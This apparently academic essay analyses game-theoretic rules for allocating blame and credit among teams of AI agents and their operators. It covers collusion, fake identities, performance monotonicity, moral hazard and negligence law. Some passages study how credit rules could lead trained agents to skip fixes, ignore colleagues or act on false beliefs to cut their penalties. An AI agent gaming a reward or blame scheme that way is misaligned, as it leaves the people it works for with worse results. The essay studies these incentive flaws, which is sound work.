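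In convex games, the rule that picks the most equal core division prevents an operator from saving money by splitting an agent, because merging never raises a group's total under that rule. The operator can still save by merging agents. In the purchase order example, B and C pay $75,000 as two agents and $60,000 as one.

Knudsen and Østerdal also found a rule that blocks merging instead, for convex games in which every agent would cause some harm alone. The rule adds agents one at a time, in order of increasing avoidable harm, and charges each agent for the harm it adds, so the agent with the largest avoidable harm bears most of the joint harm. If B and C had each caused a further $1,000 of separate harm, this rule would charge them $1,000 each and A $120,000.

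### What it costs to escape the conflict

The false invoice example shows what happens when a rule violates one of the axioms or uses information from outside the harm game. Amounts are in thousands of dollars.

| Rule | X's operator, one agent | X's operator, two agents | Y, if X is one agent | Y, if X is two agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 120 | 80 | 0 | 40 |
| Banzhaf index | 120 | 120 | 0 | 60 |
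| Shares in proportion to keys held | 80 | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Hierarchical solution, X's two agents linked and Y at one end | 120 | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value among operators | 120 | 120 | 0 | 0 |

The Banzhaf index satisfies collusion neutrality but not full allocation. X's operator cannot save anything by splitting X in two, but the split still raises Y's share from $0 to $60,000, because collusion neutrality preserves only the combined share of the agents that merge or split. The three shares add up to $180,000, the total in the proof. Collusion neutrality also applies only when two agents merge or one splits into two, so splitting an agent into three or more can lower its total, as the table of copies showed.

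Rules that divide blame in proportion to fixed weights, which do not depend on the harm game, give up the null player axiom. In *Efficiency and Collusion Neutrality of Solutions for Cooperative TU-Games*, van den Brink (2009) shows that these are the only rules that satisfy full allocation, collusion neutrality and linearity. If the rule must also be symmetric, it must divide blame equally.

Equal division passes this test because the colluding agents stay on the list. It fails in a plain merger, where it charges B and C $80,000 as two agents but $60,000 as one. Weights solve this only if a merged agent's weight equals the sum of the original agents' weights, as it does when weights are based on the number of keys or the computing power used. Such a scheme is easy to run and hard to manipulate, but it makes Y pay $40,000 for an approval that changed nothing.

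Hierarchical solutions satisfy all three axioms when only neighbours in a network can collude. If the network has no loops, any agent can be its root, with the other agents on branches below. Each agent's share of the blame is the harm of the branch that starts with it, minus the harms of the smaller branches immediately below. For the chain A–B–C with C as the root, A gets 30, B gets 90 − 30 = 60 and C gets 120 − 90 = 30. With A as the root, A gets all 120. Averaging over the three possible roots gives A 60, B 50 and C 10.

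The network removes one of the equations in the proof. If three agents with one key each form a line, the two at the ends cannot merge, so only the two neighbouring pairs' shares must each sum to $120,000. The middle agent then pays the whole $120,000 and the others pay nothing, even though all three did the same thing. If X's two agents could communicate only through Y, Y would be the middle agent and would pay everything. The division of blame would then depend on how the agents are connected, which X's operator may have chosen.

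A shared link can also raise an agent's share when the link has nothing to do with the harm. Suppose C had stopped the second batch. For the first batch, the average over roots would still charge A $20,000 and B $40,000. Without the link between B and C, A and B would pay $30,000 each. Van den Brink acknowledges this drawback of combining full allocation with collusion neutrality.

Cho and Ju prove that, on a connected network, inclusive collusion neutrality is compatible with full allocation and the null player axiom if and only if the network has no loops. For exclusive collusion, they report a stricter result by Park and Ju, which requires the network to be a single line. On a branching network, an agent that did no harm may have to take blame because it connects others that did. Teams of AI agents that all share a message board, like those in the Hugging Face attack, would meet neither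 condition.

### Charging the operator instead of the agent

The most practical solution is to group agents by operator before calculating any shares. In *Multi-Player Agents in Cooperative TU-Games*, van den Brink and Dietz (2012) compare two ways to do this when one party controls several players. In one, all of a party's players join a coalition together, so merging two of them leaves the party's share unchanged. X's operator then pays $120,000 however many agents hold its keys. In the other, each player has its own Shapley value and the party pays the sum, which is how X's operator saved $40,000.

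For damages, the version that treats each operator as a unit is better, because operators control how many agents they run. It gives engineers less detail, but a firm that runs both B and C can divide its $45,000 between them afterwards by any rule it finds useful. Mergers between operators still affect the result. If separate firms run B and C and then merge, their combined bill falls from $50,000 to $45,000. This is probably tolerable, since merging companies costs far more than changing how many agents a program starts, and a court can use the ownership at the time of the harm.

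Sempere considers fixing a canonical list of agents in advance but is reluctant, because it is often unclear what counts as an agent and it is convenient to treat an organisation as a single agent. Listing operators partly addresses these concerns, because the law already has to identify someone who can pay.

### Finding out which agents belong together

Charging operators works only if a court or platform can tell which agents each one controls. Markets for training data have the same problem, because a seller can open several accounts and submit the same data under each. A rule is false-name-proof if nobody can gain by doing this. Burnat and Davidson prove that no rule can both be false-name-proof and pay every account exactly its Shapley value, even when the only possible values are 0 and 1.

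Their alternative first links items that look alike or share a recorded source, treats each linked group as one player, and removes the effect of repeated copies. It then calculates each group's Shapley value and divides the group's payment among its accounts. In the main experiment, eight sellers each had 60 examples for a classification task, and one seller used three accounts. The table shows the payment to that seller as a multiple of what the seller would have earned by reporting honestly, averaged over 50 runs.

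| What the seller does | Shapley value by account | Groups based on similarity | Groups based on true ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divides its data among the accounts | 1.60 | 1.61 | 1.00 |
| Also submits exact copies | 1.74 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

A similarity check can identify copies but not a clean split, since the pieces of a divided dataset need not resemble one another. Lowering the threshold for a match made the problem worse, as the program then grouped data from unrelated sellers and the gain from a clean split rose to 1.84. The right threshold also varied with the data. For slightly altered copies, the strict settings that worked for images failed for news texts.

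Similarity would be even less reliable for AI agents. Two competing firms may run the same model with nearly the same instructions, while one firm's research and review agents may have little in common. Grouping these agents by behaviour would put the competing firms' agents together and separate one firm's own agents. Burnat and Davidson recommend using evidence such as account links, licence records and identity checks against clean splits. A court would need the same kind of evidence to connect X's two agents.

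Another option is to keep the Shapley value and change the table. In *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019), one party has images of the digits 0 and 8, and another has images of 2 and 8 and creates up to four replicas of itself. The second party's combined share grows with each replica when the table records the trained model's accuracy, but the two parties' totals stay equal when it uses a measure designed to be robust to copying. Applying this to blame would require a measure of harm that ignores the number of copies, which is harder to justify when the victim's loss is a fixed sum of money.

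Burnat and Davidson cite Douceur's 2002 argument that nobody can stop false identities in a distributed system without a trusted authority or a scarce resource. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) proposes a scheme that would use both. AI agents would act through an "A-corp", a registered legal entity that humans own and any collection of AIs can run. Agents need computing power, so the A-corp that holds it would have assets a court could seize. The number of agents inside an A-corp would not affect its liability. An owner could still spread its agents over several A-corps, but forming one would require disclosing its beneficial owners, so a court could count those A-corps as one party.

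## When an agent that does better is blamed more

An operator can also change its share of the blame by changing how its agents behave. If an agent's new behaviour improves the joint result, the agent should not get more blame. Triantafyllou and colleagues call this condition performance monotonicity and prove that no rule satisfies it together with full allocation, symmetry and the null player axiom. The Shapley value satisfies those three axioms, so it sometimes gives an agent more blame for doing better.

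### What performance monotonicity compares

Suppose agent i switches from behaviour x to behaviour y while the other agents behave as before. Performance monotonicity requires that

if R(y) ≥ R(x), then b(i) under y ≤ b(i) under x,

where R is the joint result. R is an expected value, so luck does not count. Triantafyllou (2023), in *Forward-Looking and Backward-Looking Responsibility Attribution in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, calls responsibility for expected results forward-looking and responsibility for a particular event backward-looking. For example, an AI agent that controls the traffic lights at a junction might adopt a schedule that shortens the average wait, and one driver might still wait far too long the next day. The axiom protects the agent if its score depends on the average wait, but not if it depends on that driver's wait.

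An agent can change its behaviour in a way that improves the actual result but raises some of its contributions to coalitions and lowers others. Contribution monotonicity doesn't restrict how the agent's blame changes in that case, so a rule can satisfy the axiom and still blame the agent more.

Mu and Najib use "monotonicity" for a property of events rather than behaviour. They state that an agent is at least as responsible for a broad, avoidable event as for a narrower event that implies it. This fails when two factories each dump enough pollutant to kill the fish. Factory A's dumping implies that the fish die, but under their definition A's responsibility is 1 for the dumping and only 1/2 for the death of the fish.

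### A patch that blocks a repair

Suppose two AI agents notice the same data leak. Each can ignore it, patch it or repair it. A repair saves the company $2 million. A patch saves $0.9 million but locks the system, so a repair by the other agent then has no effect. The savings, in millions of dollars, match the rewards in the game Triantafyllou and colleagues use for their proof.

| | Agent 2 ignores | Agent 2 patches | Agent 2 repairs |
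|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 ignores | 0 | 0.9 | 2 |
| Agent 1 patches | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Agent 1 repairs | 2 | 0.9 | 2 |

If both agents ignore the leak, the company saves nothing when it could have saved 2. Either agent could have prevented the whole loss, so the two are symmetric. Symmetry and full allocation therefore require each agent's blame to be 1.

Now suppose agent 1 patches the leak and agent 2 still ignores it. The company saves 0.9, which leaves an avoidable loss of 1.1. The company would save 0.9 whatever agent 2 did, so agent 2 is a null player and bears no blame. Full allocation therefore assigns the whole 1.1 to agent 1. Agent 1's blame has risen from 1 to 1.1, even though it cut the loss by 0.9.

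This does not violate contribution monotonicity. In the table of avoidable harm, agent 1's contribution falls from 2 to 1.1 if it joins first, but rises from 0 to 1.1 if it joins after agent 2.

### Why the Shapley value penalises the patch

Rearranging the Shapley formula for two agents shows where the extra blame comes from. Agent 1's share is

b(1) = K − ½ × (the actual result + the best result agent 2 could have reached, given what agent 1 did).

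K is the average of the best result agent 1 could have reached given agent 2's choice and the best result the two could have reached together. Agent 1's choice affects neither, so in this example K is 2 whether agent 1 ignores or patches the leak. If it ignores the leak, its share is 2 − ½ × (0 + 2) = 1. If it patches the leak, its share is 2 − ½ × (0.9 + 0.9) = 1.1. The patch improves the actual result by 0.9 but lowers the best result available to agent 2 by 1.1.

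The Shapley value therefore penalises agent 1 for blocking a repair that agent 2 was not going to make. This might be a fair criticism if agent 1 had good reason to expect the repair, but it is counterproductive as a training penalty because agent 1 would learn to ignore the leak.

The actual result matters less in larger teams. With n agents, its weight is 1/n in the Shapley value and 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ in the Banzhaf index. For ten agents, these weights are 1/10 and 1/512, and the remaining weight goes to results that other coalitions could have reached.

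Using due care as the baseline limits the problem but does not remove it. If due care means repairing the leak, all the figures in the example stay the same. But an agent that takes due care is always a null player and bears no blame, so the problem affects only agents that improve but still fall short of due care.

### The conflict without symmetry

Triantafyllou and colleagues' proof uses symmetry, but their game gives a contradiction without it. If agent 2 is the one that patches the leak while agent 1 ignores it, full allocation and the null player axiom give agent 2 a share of 1.1. Performance monotonicity then applies to both agents:

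- Agent 1 bears 1.1 after patching the leak, so it must bear at least 1.1 when both agents ignore it.
- Agent 2 bears 1.1 after patching the leak, so it must also bear at least 1.1 when both agents ignore it.

Together they must bear at least 2.2, but the loss is only 2. Full allocation, the null player axiom and performance monotonicity are therefore incompatible, even without any other axiom. Weighting the agents by culpability cannot resolve the conflict, because it arises whether or not the agents are equal.

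Leaving a small part of the harm unallocated does not resolve the conflict either. If the patch had saved only 0.01, each agent would have to bear at least 1.99 when both ignore the leak. With ten agents in the same position, the minimums would add up to 19.9, almost ten times the loss. So if a rule for n agents satisfies the null player axiom and performance monotonicity, and never allocates more than the harm, it is not guaranteed to allocate more than 1/n of the harm.

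Performance monotonicity is even more restrictive when a change of behaviour makes no difference to the result. Suppose the two factories have each dumped enough pollutant to kill the fish on its own. If A had held back, B would still have killed the fish, and A would have been a null player with no blame. Dumping gave a result no worse than holding back, so performance monotonicity does not allow A to get more blame for dumping. The same is true of B, so neither factory gets any blame.

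This is a good reason to apply the axiom only when the result strictly improves. The factories could then each bear half the blame. The data leak example would still produce a contradiction, because the patch strictly reduces the loss.

### Choosing which axiom to give up

The table shows how four rules divide the blame for the data leak, in millions of dollars.

| Rule | Both ignore: agent 1 | Both ignore: agent 2 | Agent 1 patches: agent 1 | Agent 1 patches: agent 2 |
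|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Equal division | 1 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Own avoidable harm | 2 | 2 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Average participation | 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0 |

Under equal division, each agent bears a fixed fraction of the total blame, so its blame falls whenever the result improves, but this violates the null player axiom. Blaming agent 2 after the patch is not obviously unfair, because it ignored the leak in both cases and escapes blame under the null player axiom only because agent 1 acted. But equal division would also blame an agent that could never have affected the leak.

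The own avoidable harm rule does not satisfy full allocation. An agent's share is the best result it could have reached minus the actual result. Its own behaviour affects only the actual result, so any improvement lowers its share by the same amount. The disadvantage is that when both agents ignore the leak, their shares add up to 4, although the loss is 2.

Dividing every charge by the number of agents prevents this over-allocation. Each agent then bears 1 if both ignore the leak, and agent 1 bears 0.55 if it patches the leak. Dividing by a fixed number preserves performance monotonicity, unlike scaling the charges to match the loss. But this rule still allocates nothing when no agent could have prevented any of the harm alone.

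Full allocation is the easiest axiom to give up for training penalties, because they don't have to add up to a fixed total. For damages, a court may prefer to keep the Shapley value and encourage good behaviour by other means.

Performance monotonicity matters least when the aim is to explain an event. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024), a later paper with Triantafyllou as corresponding author, uses the Shapley value to divide the effect that one agent's action had through the later actions of all the agents. An engineer can see from the shares how the effect spread, whether or not they would make good penalties.

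### Average participation

Triantafyllou and colleagues propose average participation as a compromise between own avoidable harm and the Shapley value. They call an agent pivotal if it makes a difference to at least one coalition, which means that it is not a null player. The rule takes every coalition, divides its avoidable harm equally among its pivotal members, and averages the results. A pivotal agent's share is

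b(i) = 1/(2ⁿ − 1) × the sum of D\*(S)/p(S) over all coalitions S that include i,

where p(S) is the number of pivotal agents in S. Other agents bear nothing.

In the faulty purchase order, all three agents are pivotal. A's share, in thousands of dollars, is (120/1 + 120/2 + 120/2 + 120/3)/7 = 40.

| Rule | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 70 | 40 | 10 | 120 |
| Average participation | 40 | 33.6 | 25 | 98.6 |

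C bears two and a half times its Shapley share, although the total is lower. Average participation splits a coalition's avoidable harm equally among its members, even if one of them could have prevented nearly all of it. If the warehouse rent had been $60,000 instead of $30,000, C's share would have risen from $25,000 to about $28,600, even though only A's fault caused the lease. The rule therefore violates contribution monotonicity.

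Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that it is the only rule that satisfies symmetry, the null player axiom and three further conditions:

- **Average efficiency.** The shares add up to the average avoidable harm of all coalitions with at least one member.
- **Participation monotonicity.** Suppose the same agents are pivotal in two cases. If every coalition that includes an agent has at least as much avoidable harm in one case as in the other, the agent's share is at least as large in that case.
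- **Relative participation monotonicity.** Suppose again that the same agents are pivotal in two cases, and compare two agents that are both pivotal or both not. If the avoidable harm of coalitions that include one agent rises by at least as much as that of the matching coalitions with the other agent, the first agent's share rises by at least as much.

The rule also satisfies performance monotonicity whenever the change in behaviour leaves the same agents pivotal. The best result that a coalition including agent i could reach does not depend on what i actually did, so when i improves the actual result, the coalition's avoidable harm falls by the same amount. Every term in i's share therefore falls unless p(S) changes.

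In the data leak, p(S) does change, because the patch stops agent 2 from being pivotal. Agent 1's share is (2 + 2/2)/3 = 1 if it ignores the leak and (1.1 + 1.1)/3 = 0.73 if it patches it. The patch lowers agent 1's blame, but a weak enough patch would raise it. If the patch had saved only 0.4, agent 1's share would have been (1.6 + 1.6)/3 = 1.07, so the agent would again be blamed more for doing better. A patch has to save at least a quarter of the loss here to avoid raising agent 1's blame.

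The total shrinks quickly as more agents must cooperate to prevent the harm. The four agents that could vote to halt the faulty software update can form 15 coalitions with at least one member.

| Votes needed to halt the update | Coalitions that could have halted it | Share of the harm allocated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 1 |
| 2 | 11 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.07 |

For the 100 fishermen, the rule allocates less than two billionths of a billionth of the harm, so it is unsuitable for compensation. Scaling the shares up to the full harm would bring back the original problem, because agent 1's share in the data leak would again rise from 1 to 1.1.

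### The gridworld experiment

Triantafyllou and colleagues tested performance monotonicity in a simulation where two agents jointly steer one figure across a grid of 64 cells. The figure starts on the top or left edge and earns 1 point for reaching the opposite corner. It loses 0.01 points for entering most cells, 0.02 for some, and 0.5 for the dangerous ones.

Agent A1 chooses the direction of each move. It chooses the best move with probability 0.4 and otherwise follows a personal policy, which partly ignores the extra penalty for dangerous cells. Agent A2 can override any move. When it does, the figure makes the best move, but the team receives a penalty of 0.05 for the intervention.

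The researchers trained A2 to get the best joint result it could, given a model of how A1 behaves. They varied how reliable A1 was in this model but kept the real A1 the same. A2 does best for the team when the model is correct, so a rule that satisfies performance monotonicity must blame A2 least in that case.

Own avoidable harm and average participation both passed this test. The Shapley value and the Banzhaf index, which are the same rule for two agents, both failed. Under these rules, A2 could reduce its blame by acting on a false belief about its partner.

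This is probably because, in the formula for two agents, half of the variable part of A2's share depends on the best result A1 could have reached alongside it. If A1 had made only the best moves, every intervention would have wasted 0.05. The Shapley value therefore gives A2 a reason to intervene less often than A1's real mistakes require.

The researchers also tested a rule that allocates as much blame as possible without blaming any coalition for more than its avoidable harm. It gave A2 the same blame as the "own avoidable harm" rule did. However, several divisions can meet this rule's conditions, and the researchers always chose the one that blamed A2 most.

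The experiment shows that the problem can arise when an agent learns its behaviour through ordinary optimisation, not only in a game built for a proof. It used a single small grid, so it does not establish how often the problem occurs in practice.

### The same problem with credit

Rules for dividing credit can also reward an agent for making the result worse. In *It Pays to Brag?*, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) study a creator who can produce a work in several ways, such as writing new code or building on a colleague's library. They prove that no rule can satisfy three fairness axioms and also give the creator an incentive to choose the most valuable version. The axioms are full allocation, a null player axiom and submodularity, a weaker form of additivity under which overlapping contributions earn no extra credit when counted together.

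Suppose the creator's own code would be worth 0.1, and a version that gets all its value from the colleague's library would be worth 1. Full allocation and submodularity together imply that credit for the chosen version cannot depend on the alternatives. By the null player axiom, the creator then gets 0.1 in credit for the worse version and none for the better one. Doron-Arad and Mossel show that the worse version can be worth an arbitrarily small fraction of the better one.

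Their theorem does not imply Triantafyllou and colleagues' result, because a table of avoidable harm already accounts for alternatives. But it suggests another way to avoid the conflict. Without submodularity, a rule can divide the credit equally among everyone who could have contributed to at least one version. The creator's fraction is then fixed, so the creator earns the most credit by choosing the most valuable version.

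In the data leak case, this rule would assign each agent blame of 1 if both ignore the leak and 0.55 if agent 1 patches it. It satisfies full allocation and performance monotonicity, and it doesn't blame any agent that could never have affected the leak. But it can blame an agent that did its job. In the purchase order case, if C had stopped the second batch, the loss would have been $90,000, and C would still owe $30,000 because it could have made things worse.

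*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) proposes using Shapley credit to train teams of language models, applying it to successful runs. It argues that an agent does not gain from sabotage, because sabotage shrinks the total to be shared. The paper's contribution is theoretical, and a simple case contradicts the argument. Suppose an analyst agent can either use a database agent's results or ignore them, and the database agent achieves nothing alone.

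| What the analyst does | Score with the database agent | Score without it | Analyst's Shapley credit | Loss of score if the analyst is absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the results | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.9 |
| Ignores the results | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.6 |

When the analyst ignores its colleague, the team's score falls from 0.9 to 0.6, but the analyst's own credit rises from 0.55 to 0.60 because its share of the total grows from 61 to 100 per cent.

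The last column uses a different measure, which does reward the analyst for cooperating. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) describes a training method, SHARP, that uses this kind of measure to credit each worker agent with the team's score minus the score with that agent masked out. SHARP uses this difference to approximate the Shapley value because calculating every agent's exact value would take too much computation. In this case, the approximation gives better incentives than the Shapley value, since an agent's behaviour cannot affect the score the team would get without it. But it does not satisfy full allocation, and if two agents each find the right answer independently, neither gets any credit.

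## What each rule does to the incentive to take care

An operator that expects to pay for harm can spend money to prevent it, for instance by testing an agent longer or having it check more of its inputs. How much it spends depends on how much this reduces its own payment, which may fall by much less than the harm does.

### When only the total harm is known

Suppose agents 1 and 2 choose levels of care x and y. The expected harm is 100 − 4x − 4y, and the care costs them x²/2 and y²/2. One more unit of care by agent 1 prevents 4 units of harm and costs about x, so the total cost is lowest when x is 4. The same is true of y. The expected harm is then 68 and the care costs 16, for a total of 84.

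If the agents split the harm equally, agent 1 saves only 2 for each unit of care, because half the benefit goes to agent 2. It stops at x = 2, and agent 2 stops at y = 2. The harm is 84, the care costs 4, and the total is 88. Neither agent can gain by changing its own care alone, so these choices are a Nash equilibrium. Any unequal split gives a higher total, because if agent 1 bears a fraction a of the harm, the total cost is 84 + 8a² + 8(1 − a)², which is lowest when a is ½.

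Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, proved that the problem affects every rule whose shares depend only on the total harm and add up to it. Suppose such a rule made care of 4 each an equilibrium. An agent that cut its care from 4 to 3 would save 3.5 in care costs and raise the harm from 68 to 72. To deter this, its share must rise by at least 3.5. The total is the same whichever agent cuts its care, so both shares must rise by at least 3.5. Together they would rise by at least 7, but the harm rises by only 4, so the shares can't add up to it.

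A shorter argument uses the rate at which each agent's share rises with harm. An agent takes least-cost care only if its share rises by a full dollar for each extra dollar of harm, and two shares that add up to the harm can't both do that. This argument doesn't cover rules whose shares jump at some level of harm. Border (2004), in notes also titled *Moral hazard in teams*, gives a full proof that covers them, using small cuts in care like the one above.

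The loss grows with the number of agents. With n agents of this kind, equal division achieves (2n − 1)/n² of the saving from least-cost care, which is 75 per cent for two agents and 36 per cent for five.

### Collecting more than the harm

Charging each agent for the whole harm restores the incentive to take care, but it collects 136 for a harm of 68. Deducting a fixed 34 from each bill solves most of this problem. If both agents take least-cost care, each then pays 34, and the bills add up to 68. If one agent cuts its care to 3, each pays 38, or 76 in total for a harm of 72. The threat of over-collection deters agents from cutting their care, and on average nobody overpays as long as both take least-cost care.

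Someone outside the team has to receive the surplus. Holmström saw this as a reason for firms to have owners partly separate from the workers, and expected such firms to have an advantage over partnerships that share out everything they earn. For AI agents, the outsider could be a public fund. The recipient should not be able to influence the agents, because it gains when the harm rises.

Border describes a cruder scheme that stops all payments to the team if its output falls short. The equivalent for harm is to fine both agents, for example 10 each, whenever the harm exceeds 68. An agent can save at most 8 by taking no care, so the fine deters it from doing so if its partner is careful. But both agents taking no care is also an equilibrium. If agent 2 takes none, agent 1 would need a care level of 8, which costs 32, to bring the harm down to 68 by itself, and paying the fine is cheaper.

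### Measuring fault from least-cost care

Holmström's problem disappears if a court or company can observe how much care each agent took. Let D(S) be the extra harm when the agents in S take the care they actually took and everyone else takes least-cost care. The harm of 68 that remains when everyone takes least-cost care is nobody's fault, and the victim bears it.

If agent 2's care level is 4, agent 2 is a null player and pays nothing, so by full allocation agent 1 pays all the extra harm, 4(4 − x). Including the cost of its own care, agent 1's total cost is 4(4 − x) + x²/2, which is lowest at x = 4.

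The same reasoning works for any number of agents and any pattern of harm. When all the others take least-cost care, a lone careless agent pays for all the extra harm it causes. Any change in its care therefore changes its own costs and the total cost by the same amount, and the total is lowest at least-cost care. So least-cost care is an equilibrium under every rule that satisfies full allocation and the null player axiom, including the Shapley value, its weighted versions and the nucleolus.

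This does not contradict Triantafyllou and colleagues' proof that these axioms conflict with performance monotonicity, because the equilibrium argument assumes that the other agents are careful, and the conflict arises when another agent is also at fault. In the data leak, the Shapley value penalised agent 1 for patching the leak only because agent 2 was ignoring it. If agent 2 had repaired the leak, agent 1 would have paid exactly the loss it caused, which is nothing for ignoring the leak and $1.1 million for blocking the repair with a patch.

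The failure could still matter in training, because training changes behaviour gradually. If an agent tries the patch first, its penalty rises, and it may never discover that a repair would cut the penalty to zero.

### Negligence and strict liability

Negligence law works similarly, since a party that took due care owes nothing. Landes and Posner (1980), in *Joint and Multiple Tortfeasors*, found that several kinds of liability rule lead to suitable care if courts have complete information. Kornhauser and Revesz (1998), in *Joint Tortfeasors*, use a model of two firms that dump waste in the same landfill to explain why how a court splits the damages hardly matters under negligence.

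Suppose each of two firms gains 12q − q² from dumping q tonnes, and the damage is the square of the total tonnage. Total gains minus damage are highest when each firm dumps 2 tonnes, so a well-informed court makes that the standard. If one firm dumps 3 tonnes and the other 2, the careless firm gains an extra 7 but owes the full 9 of added damage. If both dump 3 tonnes, they gain an extra 14 between them and add 20 to the damage. However the court splits the 20, at least one firm pays 10 or more for a gain of 7, so it would have done better to keep to the standard. The only equilibrium is therefore for both firms to take due care.

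This argument also needs only full allocation and the null player axiom. Suppose several agents were careless in equilibrium. Each could have paid nothing by taking due care, so none pays more than it saved by being careless, and the same holds for their combined payments and savings. But those payments cover all the extra harm, so their carelessness cannot have raised the total cost. That is impossible if due care by every agent is the only plan with the lowest total cost.

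Full allocation is essential here. Kornhauser and Revesz show that deterrence fails if each negligent firm owes only its own proportion and the victim bears the rest. The firm that dumps 3 of the 5 tonnes would then owe three fifths of 9, or 5.4, and come out ahead.

Under strict liability, firms pay for all the damage, however careful they were. Kornhauser and Revesz find that firms dump too much if they pay in proportion to the waste they dump, because each firm's extra waste also raises the other's bill. With the figures above, each firm dumps 2.4 tonnes instead of 2. For this damage formula, a proportional share is the same as the Shapley value with no dumping as the baseline. Whether the Shapley value gives good incentives therefore depends on the baseline used to measure fault.

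Kornhauser and Revesz also describe a rule that Miceli and Segerson proposed in 1991, which charges each firm for the damage its own waste adds. It gives the right incentives even under strict liability. But at 2 tonnes each, each firm pays 16 − 4 = 12, so together they pay 24 for damage of 16.

All these results assume that the parties expect to face a claim and can pay it. A firm with no assets ignores liability and dumps 6 tonnes. Kornhauser and Revesz show that if the other firm must cover the insolvent firm's share and has limited assets itself, it may also start to act as if it had nothing to lose. This "domino" effect, as they call it, occurs over a wider range of assets when solvent parties must cover for insolvent ones, so joint liability can either strengthen or weaken deterrence. The same could happen if a small company with few assets ran one of several AI agents.

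### Four rules compared

Suppose two AI agents each guard one entrance to a database, and a thief who finds either entrance open does damage of 100. Guarding an entrance properly costs 30, so the total cost is lowest when both agents are careful. The table shows what one agent pays in total, including the cost of its care.

| Rule | Other agent careful: careful | Other agent careful: careless | Other agent careless: careful | Other agent careless: careless |
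|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 30 | 50 | 80 | 50 |
| Shapley value | 30 | 100 | 30 | 50 |
| Nucleolus | 30 | 100 | 30 | 50 |
| Own avoidable harm | 30 | 100 | 30 | 0 |

Under the Shapley value and the nucleolus, an agent does better by being careful whatever the other does. Equal division has a second equilibrium in which both are careless, because a careful agent still pays half the damage that comes through the other entrance. Own avoidable harm also has this equilibrium, because closing one entrance prevents nothing while the other is open, so neither agent pays anything if both are careless.

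The ranking changes if the standard of care is wrong. Suppose that in the faulty purchase order, a sound forecast would have cost A $80,000, checking the forecast would have cost B $45,000, and reading the order would have cost C $5,000. The cheapest plan is for B alone to take care. The company then pays $45,000 for the check and loses $30,000 in warehouse rent, a total of $75,000. The table shows what happens if the agents' operators choose their care at the same time.

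| Rule | Standard of care | Who takes care in equilibrium | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | Every agent does its job | C | $95,000 |
| Shapley value | Every agent does its job | C | $95,000 |
| Nucleolus | Every agent does its job | C | $95,000 |
| Own avoidable harm | Every agent does its job | B, or else A | $75,000 or $80,000 |
| Shapley value or nucleolus | Least-cost plan | B | $75,000 |

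B's check would save $90,000 if neither A nor C took care. But B's Shapley share for skipping it is only $40,000, and falls to $30,000 once C starts reading orders. B therefore skips the check, and the company relies on the cheap review, which stops only the second batch. Under the own-avoidable-harm rule, B would owe the full $90,000 and would do the check.

The own-avoidable-harm rule makes each agent bear the whole effect of its own care, regardless of the standard or what the others do. The least-cost plan is therefore always an equilibrium under this rule, though it may not be the only one. The Shapley value and the nucleolus require someone to work out the least-cost plan first. That plan can also look strange, since here A owes nothing for making up a forecast. A company that objects to invented forecasts could penalise them separately, as a court can fine a driver for ignoring a stop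 sign.

### Why identical agents may need unequal penalties

Winter (2003), in *Incentives and Discrimination*, asks how to make care the only equilibrium when nobody can observe it. The cheapest scheme may treat identical agents differently. Suppose three agents each perform one task, and the project succeeds only if every task does. Taking care costs an agent 1 and raises its chance of success from 50% to 100%.

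If an agent's two colleagues are careful, its own care raises the chance of success from ½ to 1, and a reward of just over 2 for success is enough to make it take care. With one careful colleague, it needs just over 4. With none, its care raises the chance only from 1/8 to 1/4, and it needs just over 8. Paying each agent just over 2 therefore leaves an equilibrium in which nobody takes care. Winter's solution pays one agent just over 8, so that it takes care whatever the others do. A second agent can count on that and needs just over 4, and the third can count on both and needs just over 2. The total is just over 14, compared with just over 24 if everyone receives the largest reward.

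Penalties for failure work in the same way, except that nobody pays them if everyone is careful, so a company could threaten each agent with a penalty of 9 at no cost. But full allocation requires the penalties to add up to the harm. If the harm is 15, penalties of 8.5, 4.3 and 2.2 make care the only equilibrium. Penalties of 5 each do not, because an agent with two careless colleagues would gain only 5/8 from care that costs 1. Symmetry requires equal penalties for identical agents, so it conflicts with deterrence here. Holmström's theorem doesn't apply, because these agents cannot reduce their care by small amounts.

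Winter proves that every agent needs a different reward exactly when each additional careful agent raises the chance of success by more than the one before. Tiny differences between agents can then lead to large differences in reward. In an example from Winter's slides on the same work (2024), costs of 1, 1.00001 and 1.00002 lead to rewards of about 8, 4 and 2. A single agent performing all three tasks would need a reward of only about 3.4, because its success wouldn't depend on other agents taking care. This is another reason to hold one operator responsible for all its agents.

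This inequality is unnecessary if someone can observe care and measure fault as departure from the least-cost plan. Careful agents then owe nothing, and the Shapley value can treat identical agents the same without creating a bad equilibrium.

### Which rules guarantee an equilibrium

Agents may also choose which systems to use and who to share them with. *Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria* (Gopalakrishnan, Marden and Wierman, 2014) studies agents that choose from a set of resources and divide each resource's cost or revenue among its users. Equal division does not guarantee an equilibrium in which no agent needs to choose at random. Among rules that satisfy full allocation, only the Shapley value and its weighted versions guarantee one, including versions that give some agents a weight of zero.

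Hart and Mas-Colell's potential explains why, under the Shapley value, agents that switch resources only to lower their own share of the cost eventually stop switching. Each resource has its own potential, which falls by an agent's share when that agent leaves. When an agent switches resources, its share therefore changes by exactly as much as the sum of all the potentials. Each switch that lowers an agent's share also lowers that sum, and because the number of choices is finite, the switching has to stop.

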